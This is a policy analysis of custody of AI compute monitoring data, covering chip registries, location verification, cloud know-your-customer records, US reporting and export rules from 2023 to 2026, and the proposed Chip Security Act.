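# Who should hold compute monitoring data: governments, vendors or trusted intermediaries

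## What compute monitoring data is, and what it means to hold it

Compute monitoring data means records of who owns, rents or runs large amounts of AI computing hardware, where it is and what its users do with it. Some of these records already exist. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, log chip-hours for billing, and chipmakers give each chip a serial number. Other records would exist only if governments required them. The organisation that stores the records is the custodian. Hackers can target it for the records, and courts can order it to disclose them.

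Governments care about the hardware because it is the easiest ingredient of advanced AI for them to count. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm once it is out, but a chip is in one place at a time, and the most capable systems need thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power. Few firms make these chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that helped to lead the study, notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use products that nuclear suppliers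 control, while some steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

A more immediate motive for monitoring compute is also to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has trouble following a chip that passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user.

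### Five kinds of record

The sample entries below are invented. They concern a made-up Swedish cloud provider, Lindmark Cloud, and a made-up customer, Orrin Labs.

| Kind of record | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Chip registry entry | Chip 0041192; type H200; owner Lindmark Cloud; site Luleå, Sweden; bought from a Taiwanese server maker on 3 March 2026; declared use: cloud rental; in service |
| Location check | Chip 0041192; signed reply reached a Stockholm server after 9 milliseconds, 14 October 2026, 02:10; distance at most 1,350 km |
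| Cloud customer identity record | Orrin Labs, London; majority owner and two directors by name; no parent company; stated purpose: language models |
| Notice of a large training run or cluster | Orrin Labs; 20,000 chips at Luleå for 90 days from 1 October 2026; about 6 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Device telemetry | Chip 0041192; 14 October 2026, 02:10:30; power 690 watts; utilisation 97%; no memory errors |

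A chip registry lists individual chips with their identifiers, owners and locations. The idea took shape in 2023, when an essay in Asterisk described a register that would use the numbers manufacturers already put on chips and record when each chip changes hands, breaks or is retired. Sastry and colleagues, who credit the ledger to 2023 work by Fist and Grunewald and by Shavit, gave it the form that later proposals build on. Producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer, and auditors use the ledger to find where a chip left the lawful supply chain. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, keeps that design and adds limited, aggregated figures on data centres and cloud jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead puts the reporting duty on chip owners and data-centre operators, and rates such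 a registry as feasible in under a year.

A rival cloud company could use the registry to learn how much capacity Lindmark has, which providers rarely publish. A thief could use it to find the addresses where the chips are kept. Chips in 2023 cost $10,000 to $40,000 each, according to Asterisk, so a thousand of them would have been worth at least $10 million. A foreign intelligence service could use it to learn how much AI capacity another country has at each site.

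Location checks set an upper limit on how far a chip is from a trusted server by timing its signed reply. The sample entry rules out China, but not St Petersburg. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that favours the technique, recommends pairing the checks with a central registry. This makes sense, because a measured distance means little without a record of where the chip should be. Smugglers would probably gain the most from seeing the location records, since they could learn how often the checks run and how long a chip can go without replying before anyone follows up. A rival would learn less from these records than from the registry, though they could show early that a new site is filling up.

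Location data doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and no distance measurement can distinguish the two. This is a sound objection to relying on location alone, and it is one reason regulators also want cloud companies to know their customers. The identity records would cover beneficial owners, key personnel and the stated purpose of the work, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

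The current US basis for customer identity records is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It requires data centres and chip exporters to check whether customers have owners in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargo. The licence requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's index of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By rough arithmetic that is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of a large data centre. An earlier rule, in the Federal Register (2026), made some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer carrying out strict checks on its own customers. A US rule can therefore create identity records that are held by a company the US government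 does not much trust.

A competitor would use Lindmark's identity records as a sales list. Criminals would use them to find people to impersonate in fraudulent emails, and a foreign intelligence service would use them to find people worth recruiting.

Unlike the other records, notices of large training runs or clusters can cover future activity. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required them in the United States until it was revoked in January 2025, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that Orrin's run would cross. A rival that saw the notice would know the scale of Orrin's next model and roughly when to expect it. Sastry and colleagues observe that even inside AI companies, only a select group of employees can see some of these details. A thief could also learn from the notice when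 the finished model would be there to steal, though one who wanted the hardware would learn little beyond its location.

Telemetry, the stream of measurements that hardware reports automatically, may be the most revealing of the five. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours and could tell training apart from idling and from inference, the running of a finished model. The test flagged at least 99.9% of the training intervals, including those that Kimpson had disguised. Ordinary fleet software reports power more coarsely than a dedicated sensor, but it also reports other measurements, and Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power draw, network traffic and processor use. Someone reading Lindmark's telemetry could therefore see when Orrin's run started,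 whether it crashed and when it ended, without seeing any code.

Workload logs contain even more detail. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies account for every GPU-hour. One row of its sample database attributes 96,000 GPU-hours of research to a named user and lists the training script and dataset.

Compute monitoring records are more valuable when combined, because the serial number links telemetry to a site, the site links it to a notice, and the notice includes the customer's name. Sastry and colleagues call the aggregated reports "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". They also worry that an official who has read the reports could take a job with a competitor of the firms that filed them, a risk that database security does not address.

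### Storage, keys, search and courts

People who argue about who should "hold" compute monitoring data often mean different things by the word. They may mean storing the data, which is keeping a copy on machines one controls. They may mean being able to decrypt it, since an encrypted record can be read only with the right key. Or they may mean having legal authority to search it, which an agency may have over files it has never stored. A custodian is also subject to the courts of at least one country, and often several, which can order it to disclose whatever it has.

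Suppose an American company stores an encrypted chip registry on a server in Dublin, and a foundation in Geneva keeps the key. The Swedish regulator may search the registry when it has opened an investigation, and the foundation then decrypts the matching entries. A hacker who copies the server's data cannot read it. Neither can an American court that orders the company to produce the file, unless the order can also reach Geneva. A dishonest analyst at the regulator has neither the file nor the key, but can still look up a friend's competitor by inventing an investigation. If the foundation hands the key to the company to save money, the hacker and the court could read the file much more easily, even though it has not moved.

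A claim about who stores the data can therefore be true without settling who else can get it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, defends the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, by saying that companies keep the data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This describes storage and routine access, but not what happens when a court or an agency with legal powers asks the company for the rest of the data.

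Discussions of custody often involve two more tools, hashes and signed attestations. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the contents unless the contents are simple enough to guess. A signed attestation is a statement, such as a chip's report of its own serial number and software, that carries a digital signature made with a secret key inside the device. The recipient can check which device sent the statement and that nobody altered it on the way. Hashes help to show that a custodian has not rewritten old entries, and attestations help in judging whether the entries were accurate when they were first recorded.

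### Four custody models and four dangers

A custody model determines who stores the records. Under government custody, an agency stores them. Asterisk described a government agency as the most plausible home for a chip registry, but also allowed for an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog. Under vendor custody, the chipmaker or cloud provider keeps the records, as Nvidia does in its service for monitoring fleets of its chips.

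An independent custodian is neither the regulator nor a vendor, and stores records on others' behalf under fixed rules. The international technical body that would maintain the registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes close to this, though it would also flag risks to national regulators. An outside auditor has a right to inspect records but need not store them. For example, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies report how they use their computing power and that third parties verify the reports. Under split custody, no custodian can read the records without the cooperation of others, such as when each has only part of a key.

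Four dangers affect the choice between these models. A breach is an outsider's theft of records. Insider abuse is misuse by someone with legitimate access, like the analyst in Sweden. Commercial misuse is a vendor's use of the records for its own business. Vendors can have an incentive to do this. Some large cloud providers train AI models that compete with their customers' models, and a chipmaker that knows how hard each buyer runs its chips can better estimate what that buyer will pay for more. A foreign demand is a form of compelled access in which a government uses its legal power to make a custodian hand over records that in some sense belong to people in another country.

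A hypothetical registry of 3 million AI chips, belonging to 400 owners in 60 countries, would take up 3 gigabytes at one kilobyte per entry. It would fit on a memory stick, so a thief or a disgruntled employee could copy it quickly. Each of the 60 countries' governments would have some authority over at least one of the owners.

The custodian has to keep the registry complete as well as secret. If 1% of the chips are missing from it, 30,000 chips are unaccounted for, 50% more than Orrin Labs needs for its run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that chips sold before the registry began would need a census, and warns that governments may press companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records. No custody model fixes that, because keeping an entry secure doesn't make it true. Entries have to be checked against outside evidence, through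 the surprise audits that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends, in which inspectors compare them with factory output, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases.

The rightful user must also be able to get the records in time. Because companies develop models so quickly, Asterisk put the useful timeframe for enforcement at weeks or months, and Sastry and colleagues imagine regulators working with cloud providers to shut down an offending system immediately. If three key holders on three continents take two weeks to agree, the delay hardly matters for an audit of last year's sales, but it uses up about a sixth of Orrin's 90-day run.

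## US compute reporting rules, 2023 to 2025: who was to hold what

The first American plans for compute monitoring data combined two custody models. AI developers and owners of very large clusters would report to a government agency, which would store the reports. Cloud companies would keep their customers' identity files and send the government only certifications and reports of certain training runs. Two export rules of January 2025 then added records at data centres and chip factories. Little of this is in force now, but the drafts describe custody in some detail, and the companies that would have had to file sent the government written objections.

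### The 2023 order and the first survey

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from two groups. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk) had to describe their training plans and say who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also had to explain how they protected the weights and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order did not require a registry of individual chips or telemetry.

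The job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already surveyed defence industries under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand business information. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called this survey a pilot. The survey had to be a one-off because the existing regulations required companies to report only when BIS issued a survey, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports of AI* (2024) explains.

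BIS therefore held whatever the companies sent back. The companies' main legal protection was section 705(d) of the Act, which prohibits publishing or disclosing the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to a year.

This rule governs people's conduct, and it protects better against insider abuse than against a breach. It doesn't require an agency to encrypt files or keep them off an ordinary office network. It also lets the president decide to release the data on national defence grounds, the same grounds that justified collecting it.

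### Quarterly notices by email

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to turn the one-off survey into an ongoing reporting requirement. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 300 gigabits per second between its machines. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded these thresholds. Orrin Labs, the invented customer in the earlier examples, would not have had to report even if it were American, because its run and its cluster are both below the thresholds.

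The procedure had several steps:

1. Each quarter, a company over either threshold emails BIS a notice of its current activities and of those it plans for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April covers plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS sends back detailed questions, which the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
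4. A company that drops below the thresholds confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, and can then stop.

The companies' answers to BIS's questions would have been more useful to a thief than their notices. BIS planned to ask who possessed each model's weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, so a full set of answers would have shown which companies had the most capable models and how they guarded them. Removing the companies' names would hardly have helped, because there were at most 15 candidates and a reader who knew the industry could have guessed most of them from the size of their clusters.

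The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should be collected and stored. But the draft regulation already told companies to send their notices to an email address published in the Federal Register. BIS would later send each company instructions for filing the more sensitive answers.

The proposal also did not specify which government offices would have access to the AI reports. BIS carries out its industrial surveys at the request of offices in the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies. The proposal did not limit the data to one purpose either. According to Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), a law firm's briefing, BIS could have used the reports to design later export controls on AI models. Companies might then have supplied information that BIS used to restrict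 their own sales.

### What companies and researchers answered

The most specific complaints were about sending reports by email. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, objected to encrypting an attachment and sending its password in a separate message, because someone who has broken into the mailbox can read both. It cited recent breaches of government-held information and asked BIS to keep the reports in an isolated environment, with access controls and measures to stop anyone copying data out. It suggested that BIS model its system on the web portal that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, uses to collect security statements from software makers. CCIA (2024), which represents internet and telecoms companies, also wanted something safer than email and asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule itself.

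Supporters of the rule had a similar worry. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorise the reporting explicitly and recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. All of these commenters assumed that BIS would hold the data and argued about how it should do so.

The trade groups also worried about the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would exempt the reports, while CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final*, 2024) wanted the rule to state an exemption. Section 705(d) probably protected the reports already, because FOIA lets agencies withhold records that another statute forbids them to release. An explicit exemption would still have spared companies from arguing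 the point in court.

Companies and researchers disagreed most about how much data BIS should store. SIIA wanted companies to hand over only what the national-defence purpose required, and warned that too much data would also make the reports less useful to BIS. Researchers wanted BIS to have far more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) asked for an inventory of the chips in each cluster, its total power use, planned expansions, the recipients of any hardware sold in the past six months, and identity data on large customers. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) went further, proposing a registry of large clusters that would list their individual GPUs. Chipmakers would report big purchases, and mechanisms on the chips would eventually verify their location and use.

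With these additions, BIS would have held most of the kinds of records that, when combined, make compute monitoring data so revealing. MIRI warned that leaks would be a large security liability for the data centres, but it also argued that BIS should not accept reports with little detail merely because the data was sensitive.

MIRI proposed sorting the information into three tiers. Secret training methods, model weight locations and cybersecurity details would get the strongest protection. Safety evaluation results could go to selected agencies and partners, such as the government's AI Safety Institute, and harmless general information could circulate more freely. This seems to suit the data better than the BIS draft, which gave every submission the same legal status, since someone may need to know that a cluster exists in Ohio without needing to know how its owner guards the weights.

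Sharing also adds risk, because each new recipient is another place where the data can leak. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended written criteria for passing safety-critical information to other bodies. It also made a more ambitious proposal, that BIS act as a clearing house, sorting reports and sending them on. Written criteria would at least have settled who could see what, which the draft left unclear. But with a clearing house, the data would have been only as secure as it was at the least secure body receiving it.

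Two of the researchers' comments would have added reports from AI workers to the data BIS held. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* proposed letting employees of AI companies report misleading filings, anonymously if possible, and suggested that they use the same email address to which their employers sent filings. The Future of Life Institute also asked for a confidential channel for workers. Such reports could help BIS catch false entries, but a breach of a shared mailbox could expose employees who had informed on their employers, as well as the employers' trade secrets.

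Trade groups and researchers also disagreed about how quickly companies should report. SIIA and CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted companies to have 60 days rather than 30 to answer questions. The trade groups thought BIS had greatly underestimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Palisade wanted companies to report surprises within about a week. The researchers had the better argument if BIS meant to act on the reports. A company that filed on 15 April and decided the next day to start an unplanned 90-day run would not have to file another notice until 15 July, when the run was finishing, and its detailed answers could arrive a month after that.

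### Identity files at the cloud companies

Commerce had proposed a different arrangement for cloud computing in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep the records themselves. Providers would have recorded the name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses of each customer and of its beneficial owners, meaning people who control the customer or own at least 25% of it.

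A provider would have to keep its verification records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Only employees and outsiders who needed the records for their work would be allowed to see them. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose two years so that law enforcement could obtain the records if it later suspected an account of malicious activity. The design depended on compelled access, much like the system in which US phone companies keep call records that agencies can request.

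Commerce would routinely receive evidence about how providers verified their customers' identities. Each year a provider would certify that its identity programme complied with the rule and state how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Commerce could also inspect a written description of the programme. It could therefore identify a careless provider without building its own copy of the provider's customer list.

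The scheme avoided central files except for large training runs. If a foreign customer had used an American cloud to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to send Commerce the customer's identifying details and report that the run existed. American companies that resold cloud capacity would have had the same duties. Foreign resellers would have reported to the American provider, which would have forwarded the reports to Commerce. These reports would have given Commerce a central file on foreign AI developers.

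If providers keep the files, one successful hack exposes only one company's customers, but protecting the data depends on many more security teams. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect about 25 providers that sell directly, and as many as 1,837 firms if every American telecoms reseller also resold cloud services. Foreign resellers would keep their own files, which courts and police in their countries could obtain.

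The rule probably added little risk of commercial misuse, since Commerce believed that many providers already collected most of this information to run their businesses. The new information was most likely to be beneficial owners' details. A provider could have used the rule to learn little about a customer's training beyond what it could already see on its own machines.

Private custodians faced a maximum civil fine of $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, according to *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* by Slack, Duffy and colleagues. These penalties gave companies a strong reason to keep the files, but the duty to protect them was much looser. Providers could design their own record-keeping as long as it was secure and captured the minimum information,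 and Commerce was still asking the public whether good practices for storing such data existed.

### The export rules of January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration issued two export rules that would have created more records. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued on 13 January 2025 (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*), expanded licence requirements for advanced chips and added a control on model weights. Data-centre operators could apply for trusted status, which let them import chips without a licence for each shipment if they met security conditions and reported regularly to BIS. The operators would have kept the detailed records, and BIS would have stored the applications and reports.

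The foundry due diligence rule, issued the same week, assigned record-keeping to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs and may not know whether a customer is a front for a restricted buyer. The rule presumes that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for them. Foundries must collect identity information on some designers and report their dealings with them to BIS. These records cover less than a chip registry because they show who ordered the chips but not which data centre received them.

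A different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, protects reports made under the export rules. It keeps licensing information from public release unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. This is a lower bar than in section 705(d), which leaves the decision to the president. Neither law gives a foreign company much assurance about how American agencies share and use its data among themselves.

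| Record | Custodian | Who could see it | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the January 2024 survey | BIS | BIS; other agencies' access not specified | Section 705(d) |
| Quarterly notices and follow-up answers | BIS | BIS; other agencies' access not specified | Section 705(d) |
| Cloud customers' identity files | Cloud provider or reseller | Staff with a need to know; law enforcement through legal process | Security and access duties in the proposed rule |
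| Reports of foreign training runs | Commerce, with the underlying data at the provider | Commerce and the provider | Not section 705(d), since the proposal relied on emergency economic powers |
| Trusted data-centre operators' records | Operator, with reports to BIS | Operator and BIS | Export Control Reform Act, for licensing information |
| Foundries' records on chip designers | Foundry, with reports to BIS | Foundry and BIS | Export Control Reform Act, for licensing information |

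### What remains in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and the quarterly reporting scheme went no further. In February 2026, a tracker of Federal Register documents still showed no final rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal. The cloud proposal also stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The revocation removed the mandate for the training reports, but the mandate for the cloud proposal's identity checks remained because they were also based on an order Trump signed in January 2021.

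The public does not know what happened to the 2024 survey answers. BIS probably still has them, because revoking the order did not by itself require BIS to delete them, and federal agencies can't normally destroy records without an approved schedule. The Defense Production Act protects the answers, so revoking the order did not end that protection. But section 705 of the Act is temporary, and Congress has to renew it every few years. Companies that were required to answer the survey under one president therefore have to trust later presidents and Congresses with the results.

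In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Rules that predated it stayed in effect, as Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted. BIS sent a final rule to replace it to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. A former official told Reuters journalist Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. After the withdrawal, the government's agenda still listed the formal rescission of the Diffusion Rule as a planned rule, according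 to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*.

The May 2025 announcement did not cover the foundry rule, which is a separate regulation. The newest duties are the ownership checks on customers in the remote access rule of November 2026. Data centres and chip exporters make these checks and hold the results first. Export regulations generally require them to keep their records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. The central idea of the 2024 cloud proposal, that companies keep identity files and the government can get access to them, has therefore partly returned on a different legal basis. No general duty to notify BIS of large domestic training runs has replaced the one in Biden's order. A record of where exported chips are depends on the pending Chip Security Act.

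Meanwhile, officials have other ways to learn about frontier AI. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes oversight that increasingly relies on existing legal powers and informal coordination, including reported talks between officials and AI developers before the release of powerful models. BIS also makes growing use of letters that impose licence requirements on individual exporters. Informal channels are quicker than a rulemaking and may produce less data to steal. But when a company shares its compute plans in a meeting, no published rule governs where the notes will go or how long anyone will keep them.

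## The Chip Security Act: who would keep the location record of exported chips

The Chip Security Act would require checks on where advanced AI chips go after they leave the United States, and it would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the results. As of December 2026, the bill is part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. It does not specify who would run the checks or where most of the data would be stored.

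### Timing a reply

The method that has drawn the most attention is ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message that asks another machine to answer. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key inside it and sends the signature back.
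3. The server stops the clock and tests the signature against the chip's public key, which shows which chip answered.
4. The server halves the delay and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds, or 5 each way. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre, and within 1,500 km whatever the route. A careful operator would use the larger figure, because radio links carry signals at nearly the vacuum speed. The true distance is usually much shorter, since cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign.

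A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot make it travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Delaying the reply only widens the area where the chip might be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that this area could grow to cover the whole globe, which would make a regulator suspicious.

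Extra servers narrow the area where a chip could be. In the invented Lindmark Cloud example, a 9-millisecond reply to Stockholm could not rule out St Petersburg. If a second server in Tromsø, in northern Norway, got a reply in 7 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 1,050 km of Tromsø. That would rule out St Petersburg, which is about 1,200 km from Tromsø.

Location checks are harder to rely on near borders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the nearest part of China, so a server there would need a chip's reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip was still in Vietnam. One engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* claimed only that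 the technique could show whether a chip was in North America or northeast Asia.

The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then put the key in another device near the landmark server and leave the chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, they re-identified up to 100% of chips. The custodian would then also have to look after a database of hardware fingerprints.

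Whoever runs the landmark servers has to be honest too. A signature proves which chip answered, but only the server's clock measures how long the answer took. A corrupt operator could record 20 milliseconds as 5, and nobody could detect it from the signature. The choice of operator therefore affects whether the location record is true, as well as whether it stays private.

### What the operator of the servers learns

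The operator learns from each check which chip responded, its rough region, the network address it responded from and the time. The network address can reveal more than the delay, because it often points to a particular company or data centre. The operator doesn't see the chip's work, and the CAIS Action Fund is right that software for such checks need not read computations or monitor workloads.

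A single check reveals little, but the operator would collect many. If three servers each checked the hypothetical registry's 3 million chips once a day, they would produce 9 million results a day and over 3 billion a year. Someone who sorted these by network address could count the chips at each site and see when a company moved its hardware. Several years of results would also show how fast each country and company has been building, which an old registry can't show because it records where chips were on only one date. How long the operator keeps the results therefore matters about as much as how well it protects them.

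### What the bill would let Commerce keep

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first text, the *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025), in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga led a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42–0 in March 2026. Three months later, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

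Cotton's text and Huizenga's amendment would both allow Commerce to keep a record of the covered chips, including each one's location and current end user, and to require companies to supply the information. For exported chips, this amounts to a registry held by the government, though neither text requires Commerce to create one. The two texts differ on much else.

| Question | May 2025 Senate text | June 2026 House amendment |
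|---|---|---|
| When would the requirement start? | 180 days after enactment | Within a year, after a report to Congress and proposed rules |
| Which methods count? | Location verification fitted to the chip product | On-site audits, attestations by trusted companies, pings to a landmark server, or other methods Commerce accepts |
| Who must supply data for the record? | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in a covered chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |
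| What triggers a report to BIS? | Credible information that someone has diverted or tampered with a chip | Possibly any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern, after time for repairs |
| Do export-control confidentiality rules apply? | No express provision | Yes, by reference to section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act |
| What about local data laws abroad? | Not addressed | Commerce must explain how its rules would work with them |
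| Could Commerce add workload checks or disable chips? | Commerce must study both | Workload checks not mentioned; no duty to require a kill switch |

The wider duty to supply data makes sense for catching smugglers, because the licence holder may be an honest exporter that lost track of a chip three sales ago, while a distributor or the firm guarding the building knows where it went. But many more companies would then compile location data and send it to BIS, and each of them could leak it.

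The new reporting trigger could produce many reports about chips that nobody has stolen. If a weekly check failed for one chip in a thousand because of broken cables or maintenance, the 3-million-chip registry would record 3,000 failures a week. The amendment lets Commerce give companies a reasonable time to fix such faults first. BIS would still have to sort through the remaining reports, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

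Section 1761(h) is the same confidentiality rule that protected licensing information under the January 2025 export rules, and it also covers evidence from investigations. Daily location results for a chip that needed no licence fit less clearly into those categories, so a company might want the final rule to name them. Congressional committees can still obtain the information by requesting it. The amendment also applies section 1762, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review. The amendment separately requires some public consultation, but a company that thought Commerce was collecting too much would still have few ways to challenge the collection in court.

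Neither section sets a standard for storage. The amendment directs Commerce to ask the public how companies should securely share information, and to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it later considers stronger mechanisms. It does not set a retention period, require encryption or list the agencies that may search the record. Commerce would have to settle these matters in regulations.

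The provision on foreign data laws deals with possible conflicts with data localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside a country's borders. If a country treated the location of its data centres as such data, US law could require a local operator to report to Washington while local law forbade it. Commerce could perhaps accept a yes-or-no answer from a server inside the country and leave the detailed results there. That would respect local law, but it would put the evidence within reach of the local police and courts. The amendment offers only flexibility and leaves the solution to Commerce.

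The record could also be incomplete, because the amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. A front company could buy chips from an American distributor and smuggle them out, and those chips might never appear in the record.

### CSET's choice of custodian

In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assessed the checks and went further than the bill on who should run them. It recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Companies would choose their own methods at first, and after a testing period BIS could require whichever worked best. The location data would presumably start out spread across many companies and move to a central system later.

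CSET proposes making one kind of body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several sales. That body could be BIS itself, the chip designers, or trusted third parties. CSET would centralise the duty because owners might not comply. If the duty passed to each new owner, a reseller that was smuggling chips would be expected to report them missing.

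Each candidate has an advantage. BIS already has the licence files, which name approved destinations and users. A chip designer such as Nvidia knows its chips' serial numbers and can update their software. A third party sells no chips and makes no export policy, so it has less reason to distort the results.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect their reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer would have the clearest conflict, because every alert could lose it a customer and expose a failure in its own sales checks. It would also see how its customers were growing, which would interest its sales staff. BIS is an American agency, so foreign buyers may suspect it of using the checks to gather intelligence.

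Separating the two jobs could also reduce what each body knows. The server operator could identify chips by code numbers, while BIS or the designer kept the list linking each code to an owner and an approved site. The operator would still see network addresses, which would often reveal the owner, but a thief who broke into its servers would find it harder to match chips to owners. CSET's arrangement would allow this but not ensure it, because each body could still keep a full copy of the records.

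The third party would also need BIS to certify it and someone to fund it. Finance and nuclear inspection offer some evidence on whether such bodies stay independent. Even if it did, an American operator would be subject to American court orders, so a buyer in the Gulf would gain some protection from Nvidia's commercial interests but little from the US government.

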